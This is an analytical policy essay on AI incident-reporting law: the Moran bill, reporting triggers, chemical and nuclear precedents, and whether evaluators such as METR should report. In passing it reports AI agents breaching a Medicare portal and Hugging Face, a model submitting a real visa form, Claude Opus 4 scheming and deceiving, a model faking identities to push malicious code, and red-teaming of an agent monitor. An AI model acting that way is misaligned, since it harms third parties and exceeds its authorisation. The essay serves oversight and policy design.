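- *Additions.* Commerce can add other capabilities and incidents by regulation.

The entries on hacking, AI research and weapons apply only if the possible consequences for national security or public safety are serious, but they can apply before anyone is harmed. This is a big improvement on the state laws. In the opening example, the developer would have to report its January 10 test result by January 17, before staff began using the model.

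The deadline is seven days after the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred, and Commerce must require faster reports of imminent or ongoing dangers. The first report can be incomplete, as long as the developer sends updates. This would discourage the common practice of delaying a report until an internal investigation is finished. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. The company later apologized for trying to finish its own investigation before sharing what it knew.

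The fines could be much larger than the states'. Commerce could charge up to $2 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately. If the developer in the opening example said nothing until the attack on July 20, it would be 184 days late and could owe as much as $368 million.

In return, the bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer, and bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Agencies could still use the information to prevent or respond to a danger, or to punish a failure to report. They could also sue over the underlying incident using evidence from elsewhere. It isn't clear where preventing a danger ends and regulating the developer begins. If Commerce blocked a model's release after reading a report, the two sides would presumably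 disagree about which it was.

The compromise helps explain the bill's appeal to people who dislike regulation. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network praises the bill for informing the government about dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate".

The bill's prospects are uncertain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), and PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists two Democratic cosponsors, who joined in August, but no votes. Even the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had not reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

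### Tests, luck and other details of the bill

Like the state laws, the bill exempts some of the bad behavior that developers provoke in tests. The exemption applies only if the behavior came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production, and the behavior does not indicate that the model would do something similar in deployment. This is narrower than the state laws' exclusion, though the developer itself would judge whether the third condition is met. The exemption also covers only attempts to resist control, so a developer could not use it to ignore a dangerous hacking ability found in a test.

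It is unclear whether this wording covers the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. The exemption would not apply, because nobody designed the test to elicit this behavior. But the episode might not be on the list at all, since the website was open to the public and the model may only have been trying to finish its task. The attack on Hugging Face is much easier to classify, because the agents clearly gained unauthorized access to another company's systems.

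The near-miss clause covers dangers that the developer's own safeguards did nothing to stop. The developer might have to report an attack that failed because the targeted hospital had happened to fix the flaw the night before, but not one that the developer's monitoring system blocked. Excluding blocked attacks keeps the number of reports down, because working safeguards presumably stop many attacks every day. But it also leaves out cases in which several safeguards failed and only the last one held, which a safety engineer would want to know about.

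A larger problem is deciding which models the bill covers. Commerce would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds", giving particular weight to whether a model has the listed capabilities. If the thresholds depended on capabilities alone, Commerce might have to know what a secret model could do before it could tell whether the developer had to report the model. A threshold based on computing power, like those in the state laws, would avoid this problem.

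### Crossing a capability threshold

Several developers have already defined levels of ability at which they promise to take more precautions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes thresholds based on what a model can do from thresholds based on the severe harm that could result. OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking is of the first kind. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

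1. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
2. It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The best argument for using such thresholds is that the developer has to test for them anyway and has said in advance that crossing one matters.

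A threshold can produce a fairly clear answer, as it did for OpenAI's Astra. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In separate tests with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

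The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later ran its own test and concluded that the result supports OpenAI's critical rating for both versions of Astra. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both versions broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test was easier in some ways because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

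The main problem with thresholds is that a model can be dangerous without reaching them. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "high", one level below "critical", before Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the law had required a report only at the critical level, OpenAI would not have had to report Sol's hacking ability before the attack.

Thresholds also stop being useful once a model has passed the highest one. GPT-6.2 Astra could be far more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra without crossing another threshold, and a test on which a model has already scored 100% can't show further improvement.

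Models close to a threshold are hard to classify too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that small changes in a prompt or a model's settings can affect results. A law could therefore require a report as soon as the developer can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI reached that point with Astra on August 6, so a seven-day deadline would have expired on August 13. A deadline that started only with the confirmation on September 1 would have expired on September 8, five days after the release that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced.

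### A rise over the previous model

A trigger based on improvement would require a developer to report a new model that was much better at something than the last one, even if nobody had foreseen the danger and set a threshold for that ability. Safeguards designed for the previous model are also most likely to be inadequate after such a jump.

The difficulty is deciding how big a rise should count. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for the evaluator METR that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If growth is steady, the number of months it takes to rise by a fraction *r* is:

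t = 3.6 × log₂(1 + r)

For a 25% rise, *r* is 0.25 and *t* is about 1.16 months, or 35 days.

| Rise that triggers a report | Average time between reports |
|---|---|
| 25% | 35 days |
| 50% | 64 days |
| 100% | 110 days |
| 900% (a tenfold increase) | 12 months |

If a 25% increase in time horizon triggered a report, a developer at the frontier would file about ten reports a year, and the regulator might as well ask for one every month. A much higher trigger would produce fewer reports but could miss a smaller improvement that mattered more. Time horizons measure ability rather than risk, so a 25% longer time horizon doesn't mean 25% more risk. Going from 20 hours to 25 might change little, or it might let a model complete a serious attack.

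The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose a law requires a report when a model is at least 25% more capable than its predecessor, and a developer releases ten models that each improve by 20%. The developer never has to report, though the last model is more than six times as capable as the one before the series began. Measuring from the last *reported* model would fix this.

Developers could also choose among very different measurements. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking challenges at several levels of difficulty:

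| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 350% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 100% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 129% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | None |

The rise would look huge if measured only on the easy challenges, but would not show up at all on the elite ones alone. A regulator would have to specify the test in advance and keep replacing it as models improved.

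### When is a higher score a real rise?

Even with an agreed test, an improvement could be due to chance. Suppose an old model solves 20 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 30. The usual way to check is to divide the difference by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, *p* is their average and *n* is the number of tasks each model attempted. The result is *z* = 1.63, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 10% of the time. With 400 tasks each and the same success rates, *z* would be 3.27, and the probability would fall to about 0.1%.

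This calculation assumes that the two sets of results are independent. If both models attempted the same 100 tasks, the developer can instead look at the tasks where their results differed. If the old model solved 20 tasks and the new one solved those plus 10 more, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is 0.2%. If the new model solved 25 tasks that the old one had failed and failed 15 that the old one had solved, the probability is about 15%, even though the scores are still 20 and 30. A rule would therefore have to specify the method of analysis in advance, as the EU does in its trend reporting for medical devices.

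Developers run many tests, which creates another problem. If a model has not changed and the developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer could reduce this to about 5% by using a stricter significance level of 0.25% for each test, but it would then miss more real improvements. For example, a rise from 20% to 30% on 200 tasks is significant at the 5% level but not at the 0.25% level.

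A rise that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so ignoring it would be a mistake. If a model's score on a bioweapons test goes from 20 to 30, the best guess is that the model has improved, even if the difference isn't significant. The 5% level is a scientific convention for limiting false alarms, and a regulator who worries about catastrophes should care at least as much about missing a real increase in risk.

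Very large jumps are easier to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if Sol had made only four attempts, the probability of such a complete split by chance would be about 1 in 1,800. The 12 successes are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. They also came from a single network, so they don't show how often Astra would break into others.

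Changes in a model's behavior are harder to measure than changes in its ability. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack surrounding security systems when a hacking task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and the newer Astra in none, which suggests that Astra is safer. But on September 28, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results could be right, so a developer with a duty to report a rise in misbehavior could cite the first test to argue that there was none, and a regulator could cite the second to dispute that.

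The tests also change. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations after releasing Astra and added the model's results on the new versions. Comparing those results with an older model's scores is informative only if the older model was also tested on the new versions.

### A finding that undermines the safety case

A developer could instead have to report when it learns something that undermines its reasons for considering a model acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice uses this trigger for when signatories must update their Model Reports. The trigger covers cases in which a model hasn't changed but turns out to be more dangerous than people thought. It also avoids most unimportant reports, because a typical test result doesn't change anyone's mind about whether a model is safe enough.

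Arnold and Llerena similarly propose basing reporting on the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected findings, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They expect the list of reportable events to change, since a surprising kind of incident may become less worth reporting once people understand it well.

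Suppose a developer decides to release a model partly because it refuses at least 90% of dangerous hacking requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If someone found a trick that cut Astra's rate to 59%, it would answer 41% of these requests instead of 8.5%, almost five times as many. The developer would have to report this because it had written down that it was relying on the 90% figure. The overall risk might rise by less, because OpenAI has other protections besides refusals.

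This trigger's main weakness is that it depends on an earlier judgment. In January, the developer in the opening example has not yet made a case for releasing the hacking model, so there may be nothing for a finding to undermine. The developer's reasons would also have to be specific enough for a finding to contradict them, as with the EU's Model Reports.

### A failed safeguard or a leaked model

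Theft of a model's weights is probably the clearest trigger, because it happens at a particular time and nobody has to measure a rise in risk. The consequences may also be permanent, since the developer can't take the weights back and a thief can copy them indefinitely and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The Moran bill covers theft, and also attempted theft if the developer thinks the thief had a credible chance of success. Unlike the state laws, the bill does not require a death or injury.

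It is harder to decide which failed safeguards should count, because minor failures happen all the time. Astra didn't refuse the remaining 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests, and a report about each one would be useless. A law would need some measure of severity. OpenAI says in its announcement that it is working with others in the industry on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which might eventually provide one. The law could then require developers to report, for example, only techniques that work for many kinds of dangerous request and that they can't quickly block.

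The Moran bill does not list failed safeguards as a reason to report. A developer must describe any safeguard failure in a report it is already filing, but a newly published jailbreak would not require a report unless it also fit one of the listed reasons. The Commerce Department could add jailbreaks to the list by regulation.

This trigger's biggest weakness is that it doesn't cover dangers that arise when everything works as intended. The hacking model in the opening example hasn't leaked, and none of its safeguards has failed.

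### A change in use or access

Even if a model doesn't change, it can become riskier because more people use it or because they use it differently. If one person in 100,000 would use a hacking model to attack a hospital, expanding access from 100 vetted testers to 10 million customers would raise the expected number of such users from 0.001 to 100. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to expand access later for defensive work, which might change the model's risk profile.

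New products can also increase a model's risk. On September 29, OpenAI added a description of "dots", always-on agents that run on the existing model, to Astra's safety documentation. An agent that works all day without supervision can do more damage than a chatbot that waits for each question.

The strongest argument for this trigger is that the developer usually controls the change and knows its date, so a law can require the report in advance. In the opening example, the report could be due before internal use began in February. But developers change their products constantly, and most changes are harmless, so a workable rule would probably name a few important steps, such as first internal use, public release, removal of safeguards for some users and publication of the weights. The rule would still miss changes that the developer doesn't control or know about, such as a free tool that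 someone else builds for the model.

### What regulators did with "substantial"

American law has used similarly vague words for chemicals and nuclear parts since the 1970s, and regulators have had to decide what they mean.

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, requires companies that make, process or distribute chemicals to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The act doesn't define a substantial risk, but in 1978 the EPA interpreted the term as a risk of considerable concern, judged by how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. For very serious effects such as cancer and birth defects, the EPA gave less weight to how many people had been exposed. Companies could not count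 a chemical's economic benefits against its risk, and they did not have to wait for conclusive proof. The EPA interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days, which it later changed to 30 calendar days.

This guidance was sensible, but many companies still reported too little. In 1991, the EPA offered reduced and capped penalties to companies that searched their files for studies they should have submitted. More than 100 companies turned in over 10,000 studies. Some of the failures to report were probably honest mistakes by staff who thought a toxic effect in rats wasn't a "risk" unless people were exposed to enough of the chemical.

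Other cases were harder to excuse. The EPA accused DuPont of withholding findings about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that it could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont settled in 2005 for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects.

The nuclear rule, known as Part 21, applies to companies that supply safety-related parts as well as to those that run nuclear plants. They must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines this as a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of the public, which replaces one vague phrase with another. But the rule also sets out a procedure:

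1. Someone finds that a part departs from the technical requirements in the purchase documents.
2. The company has 60 days to evaluate whether this could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the commission an interim report.
3. If the answer is yes, staff must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days.
4. The company must notify the commission within two days after that and follow up in writing within 30 days.

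A supplier that does not know enough about a plant to judge whether a faulty valve is dangerous must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate the danger.

Part 21 is useful because its process begins with a concrete question, whether the part matches its specification, and limits how long a company can take to decide whether the problem is substantial. AI models rarely have such specifications, but a developer's written safety case could serve as one. The developer would have a deadline for evaluating any result that contradicted the safety case, and would have to report any evaluation it didn't finish in time.

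In 2011, the commission's inspector general found signs that, despite this procedure, operators of more than a quarter of US reactors had failed to report some defects, partly because the rules and guidance were unclear.

### Fixed lists and broad standards

The table applies the five triggers and the Moran bill to four cases in which nobody has been harmed yet.

| Trigger | Test shows a new model can hack without help | Outsider's free tool gives a released model that ability | Trick defeats a released model's safeguards | Thief copies the weights |
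|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Yes | Only if the developer tests the model with the tool | No | No |
| Rise over the previous model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Undermined safety case | Only if there already is one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed safeguard or leak | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change in use or access | Not until use begins | Only if the rule covers outside tools | No | Yes |
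| Moran bill | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |

With a fixed list of events and findings, developers know what to look for, the regulator can tell when they have missed something, and a company can't avoid reporting stolen weights by arguing that the theft was insignificant. But someone has to write the list before knowing what will go wrong, and a badly chosen word can exclude the case the list was mainly meant to cover.

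The Moran bill's entry on AI research may have this problem. Read literally, it applies only when a model speeds up AI development *without being prompted*, but AI mostly does research because an employee tells it to. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That conclusion would probably fall outside the entry, even though the entry seems meant to cover exactly this kind of development.

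A broad standard, such as a duty to report any substantial increase in risk, has no such gaps. But it leaves the decision about what to report to a company that would rather not report, and a regulator may learn of a bad decision only years later, as the EPA did with DuPont. A vague duty can also produce defensive reports, as it has in banking.

It therefore makes sense to combine a list with a broader duty. The list would cover the clearest cases, and the broader duty would cover the rest by requiring a report when new information undermines what the developer has told the authority. The Commerce Department's power to add items to the Moran bill's list is a partial substitute for the broader duty, but writing a regulation takes months, and frontier models can change a great deal in that time.

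### Added risk or total risk

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and a competitor's public model can already do the same. The new model's total, or absolute, risk is high, but its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools, may be close to zero.

Some developers' policies take marginal risk into account. In its 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. OpenAI's framework from the same year allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Moran bill's entry on weapons also has a marginal element, because it covers help to people who "would not otherwise possess such capabilities".

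There is a good case for using marginal risk to decide whether to *restrict* a model. Blocking one model does little good if would-be attackers can switch to another just as capable. It's also unfair to hold a company responsible for a danger that would exist without its model.

Marginal risk is a much worse basis for deciding whether to *report*. If five companies had equally dangerous models, each could conclude that its own added nothing because the other four were already available. The authority might then receive no reports, although it could reduce the danger considerably by getting all five to improve their safeguards. It also needs to know the total risk so that it can help hospitals and other likely targets prepare for attacks, whichever company's model the attackers use.

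The chemicals law has a better exception, which excuses a company from reporting information it knows the EPA already has. An AI law could copy this by excusing a developer only when the authority already knew about the danger of that particular model. The developer could still explain in its report how little risk it thought the model added.

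## Should evaluators have to report as well as developers?

In the opening example, the developer and the outside firm that helped with the tests both know in January what the new model can do. The AI laws and bills described so far would require only the developer to report it. If the developer kept quiet, the firm might have to break its confidentiality agreement to warn the government, and it would probably lose a client.

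There is a good case for requiring evaluators to report too, but it depends on how they get access to models. Most of them see unreleased models only because a developer lets them, and a developer may show them less if they have to report what they find. This would matter much less if developers had to give evaluators access. The United States is moving slowly in that direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It's unclear what happens to a developer that doesn't.

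### What evaluators may say today

A private evaluator can publish what its agreement with the developer allows. The nonprofit METR usually describes its terms in its reports, and they vary a lot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the thread reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. By contrast, when METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text. METR had 10 business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

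The terms became more generous in October, when Anthropic announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over those assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

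METR also sets its own limits on disclosure. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". These rules are reasonable for an organization that holds other organizations' confidential information, but a researcher who saw something alarming would break them just by telling a colleague on another project which company had made the model.

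Apollo Research, a London evaluator that looks for deceptive behavior in models, faced the situation in the opening example. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside Anthropic. The public learned of this in May, when Anthropic released a later version and published its safety document, called a system card. Neither Apollo nor Anthropic had a legal duty to tell an authority any earlier.

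Government institutes are in a better position because they are already part of a government. The UK's AI Security Institute can presumably take a worrying result straight to ministers, and it publishes some results, as it did with Astra. But no law sets a deadline for it to pass on its findings or specifies which other governments it must warn.

### Anthropic and METR in 2026

In its second Risk Report, published on August 14, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models (models with aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after discovering an eleven-month gap in its automated filters.

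METR published two reviews of this report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on October 20 under older and stricter terms. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but did neither. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

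METR saw much more for the second review and a longer assessment, both published on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models themselves.

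METR disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company was to danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic publicly claimed a speed-up below a factor of 2, but its private report was closer to METR's view, adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", as Brinsa recounts.

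METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the assessment. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal. This protection is useful because readers at least know they are relying on METR's judgment.

### What a duty would have changed

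METR published its main conclusions anyway, so a duty to report would mostly have changed who saw the evidence and when. An authority could have received the forecasts and measurements that the public did not see. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a fair reason to withhold these from the public, but a poor reason to withhold them from a regulator that keeps reports confidential, as California does.

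METR's disagreement became public 83 days after Anthropic's report. If evaluators had to report, officials could also have learned of it sooner. For example, if METR had reached its view by September 15 and had seven days to report it, officials would have known by September 22, about six weeks before the public.

The duty's wording determines whether it would have applied. On METR's main measure, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. METR might have had nothing to report if the law required a report when an evaluator reasonably believed that a developer had crossed a threshold, but it would have had to report if the law required one when an evaluator couldn't rule this out.

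A duty to report findings would also not have covered Anthropic's decision, midway through the assessment, to drop a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question. METR therefore had no finding to report. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but an authority might still want to know. A good rule would require evaluators to report when a developer withdraws access that it had agreed to give.

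### Laws that bring outsiders in

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on how to report, keep and publish the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), so at least some of the findings should become public.

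These audits will probably be good at catching broken promises but much worse at catching new dangers. Suppose the developer in the opening example never promised in its safety framework to tell anyone about a jump in hacking ability. An auditor could learn of the January test, see that the developer followed its framework, and conclude that it had complied. Annual reports are also slow, and the law's 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines are for developers, so an auditor who discovered that a developer was hiding a critical safety incident would have no such deadline.

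The SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft in early December. Government staff could then see the January result in January, much as federal inspectors see problems at a nuclear plant. But Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the summer of 2028.

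Companies have voluntarily promised something similar. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access to check its safety practices and "report incidents". In the passage, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes in full, he doesn't specify who would receive the reports. That month, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

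### Why bind evaluators?

A second reporter gives the authority another chance to hear about a danger. How much this helps depends mostly on what the evaluator gets to see. Suppose a developer reports 70% of the findings that it should. If an evaluator sees 40% of the rest and reports 90% of those, the authority hears about:

0.70 + (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.90) ≈ 81%

If the evaluator sees only 10% of the findings that the developer withholds, the total is 73%, barely better than with no second reporter. The lower figure may be more realistic, since a developer that hides a result from the government has reason to hide it from evaluators too.

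Evaluators can also disagree with a developer about a result both have seen, which is useful when the developer is slow to reach an unwelcome conclusion. METR and Anthropic read much the same evidence about the August threshold but weighed it differently. An authority that heard from both would at least know the question was unsettled.

A duty on evaluators to report may matter more for the pressure it puts on developers than for the reports it produces, as the SEC argues about company auditors. A developer that knows its evaluator must tell the government by a set deadline has a strong reason to report before then.

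Evaluators' own tests can also go wrong. Anthropic says that during a test by the UK's institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. When a model misbehaves on an evaluator's computers, the evaluator may know about it first, so if the law binds only the developer, the report can be delayed by days until the developer finds out.

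### The objections

If evaluators had to report, companies might give them access less often. METR, which has been unusually successful at getting access, has acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether it gets access in future. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders could investigate only because OpenAI agreed. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, instead want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. I think the objection about access is right for evaluators whom companies invite. It's much weaker once the law requires developers to hire an auditor, because they must have one even if they choose who it is. They might still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, which is another reason to make them announce dismissals.

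Others, including METR's own staff, doubt that evaluators see enough to judge. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

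But an evaluator can report what it saw, what the company refused to show it and what it still doesn't know, and leave officials to judge the risk. The duty could also cover only what evaluators come across in their normal work, as it does for British bank auditors. The greater danger is that officials will treat an evaluator's silence as proof that a model is safe, when the evaluator may have missed a problem because it had only ten days and a questionnaire to work with.

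Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. An auditor has an obvious conflict if the developer chooses and pays it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for its November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. But Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a research center with some of them. One member of the November team was offered a job at Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

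A legal duty would make it easier for evaluators to report a company where they have friends. But they would still have to judge whether a result was serious enough to report, which is where friendship could do the most harm. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can spot those who are too friendly with the company. Reports to an authority should include the underlying evidence for the same reason.

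Small organizations would also face new legal risks. A developer could sue an evaluator for revealing trade secrets, and a regulator could fine it for revealing too little. METR could probably afford lawyers, since its *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million raised in six months, but a university group with four researchers could not. Keeping more evidence also makes evaluators more attractive to thieves. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems this year, a stolen access key in March and a failed attempt to reach internal data in May, and treated both as near misses.

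An AI law could protect evaluators from lawsuits, as existing law does for company auditors, and limit fines to those who knowingly hide something. Without these protections, I expect careful evaluators would stop taking the work, leaving it to careless ones.

The least convincing objection is that the two reports would duplicate each other. There are so few frontier developers that officials would have little extra to read, and an evaluator that agreed with the developer's report could simply sign it. If the two accounts differed, officials would want to know why.

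### Four designs

The table shows what would happen in the opening example if an outside evaluator saw the January 10 test result and the developer said nothing. It assumes a seven-day deadline, like the one in Representative Moran's bill.

| Design | When the authority hears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator tells the developer first, and the authority if the developer fails to act | January 19, if the evaluator gets two extra days | The evaluator may accept a fix that doesn't work |
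| Developer and evaluator each have a duty | January 17 | Developers may withdraw voluntary access |
| Evaluator may report and has legal protection | Whenever the evaluator chooses | The evaluator may never choose to |
| Only government evaluators report | Almost at once, if they saw the test | Nothing happens if they didn't |

American company auditors use the first design. It puts little burden on developers, and it can work with AI too. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. But it's hard for an outsider to know whether a fix has worked. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the live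 system, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. A developer also can't patch a new hacking ability as it would a fault, so the authority would need to know about it however well the developer responded.

Parallel duties avoid this problem, and the evaluator can tell the developer at the same time. But these duties put the evaluator's access at risk, so this design makes most sense for auditors whom developers are legally required to hire.

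Legal permission is the least demanding of the four. It would override confidentiality agreements when an evaluator reported a serious danger in good faith to a named authority. With that permission, Apollo could have taken its warning about Claude Opus 4 to a government in 2025 without asking Anthropic. But an evaluator who wants to be invited back would still have good reasons to say nothing. Even so, permission is worth having, whether or not a duty to report comes later.

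Relying on government evaluators avoids the problems of contracts and client relationships, since they have no business to lose. Companies may also be more willing to show secrets to officials than to a nonprofit that shares offices with people from rival firms. But this design depends entirely on one institution. If it is short of staff, or if the politicians who oversee it don't want to hear bad news about a favored company, no one else is required to report. A government might also withhold a warning that a hospital in another country needed.

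The law could combine these designs by permitting every evaluator to report now and requiring auditors to report once developers must admit them. Voluntary testing would remain about as attractive to developers as it is today, though some might still worry about an evaluator that was free to report.

### Independent researchers

Many flaws are found by people who have no agreement with the developer, such as academics and hobbyists who test released models through ordinary accounts. A duty to report would suit them badly, because they are numerous and often anonymous, and someone who stumbled on a jailbreak at home could hardly be expected to know the law. Many want to report what they find but don't know whom to tell, or fear that the company will close their account or sue them for breaking its terms of use.

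*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three ways to make reporting easier. It draws on software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report flaws and sometimes pay them for it. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies could reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it was. Developers would run disclosure programs that covered a wide range of flaws, and would promise not to punish researchers who followed the rules. New shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affected.

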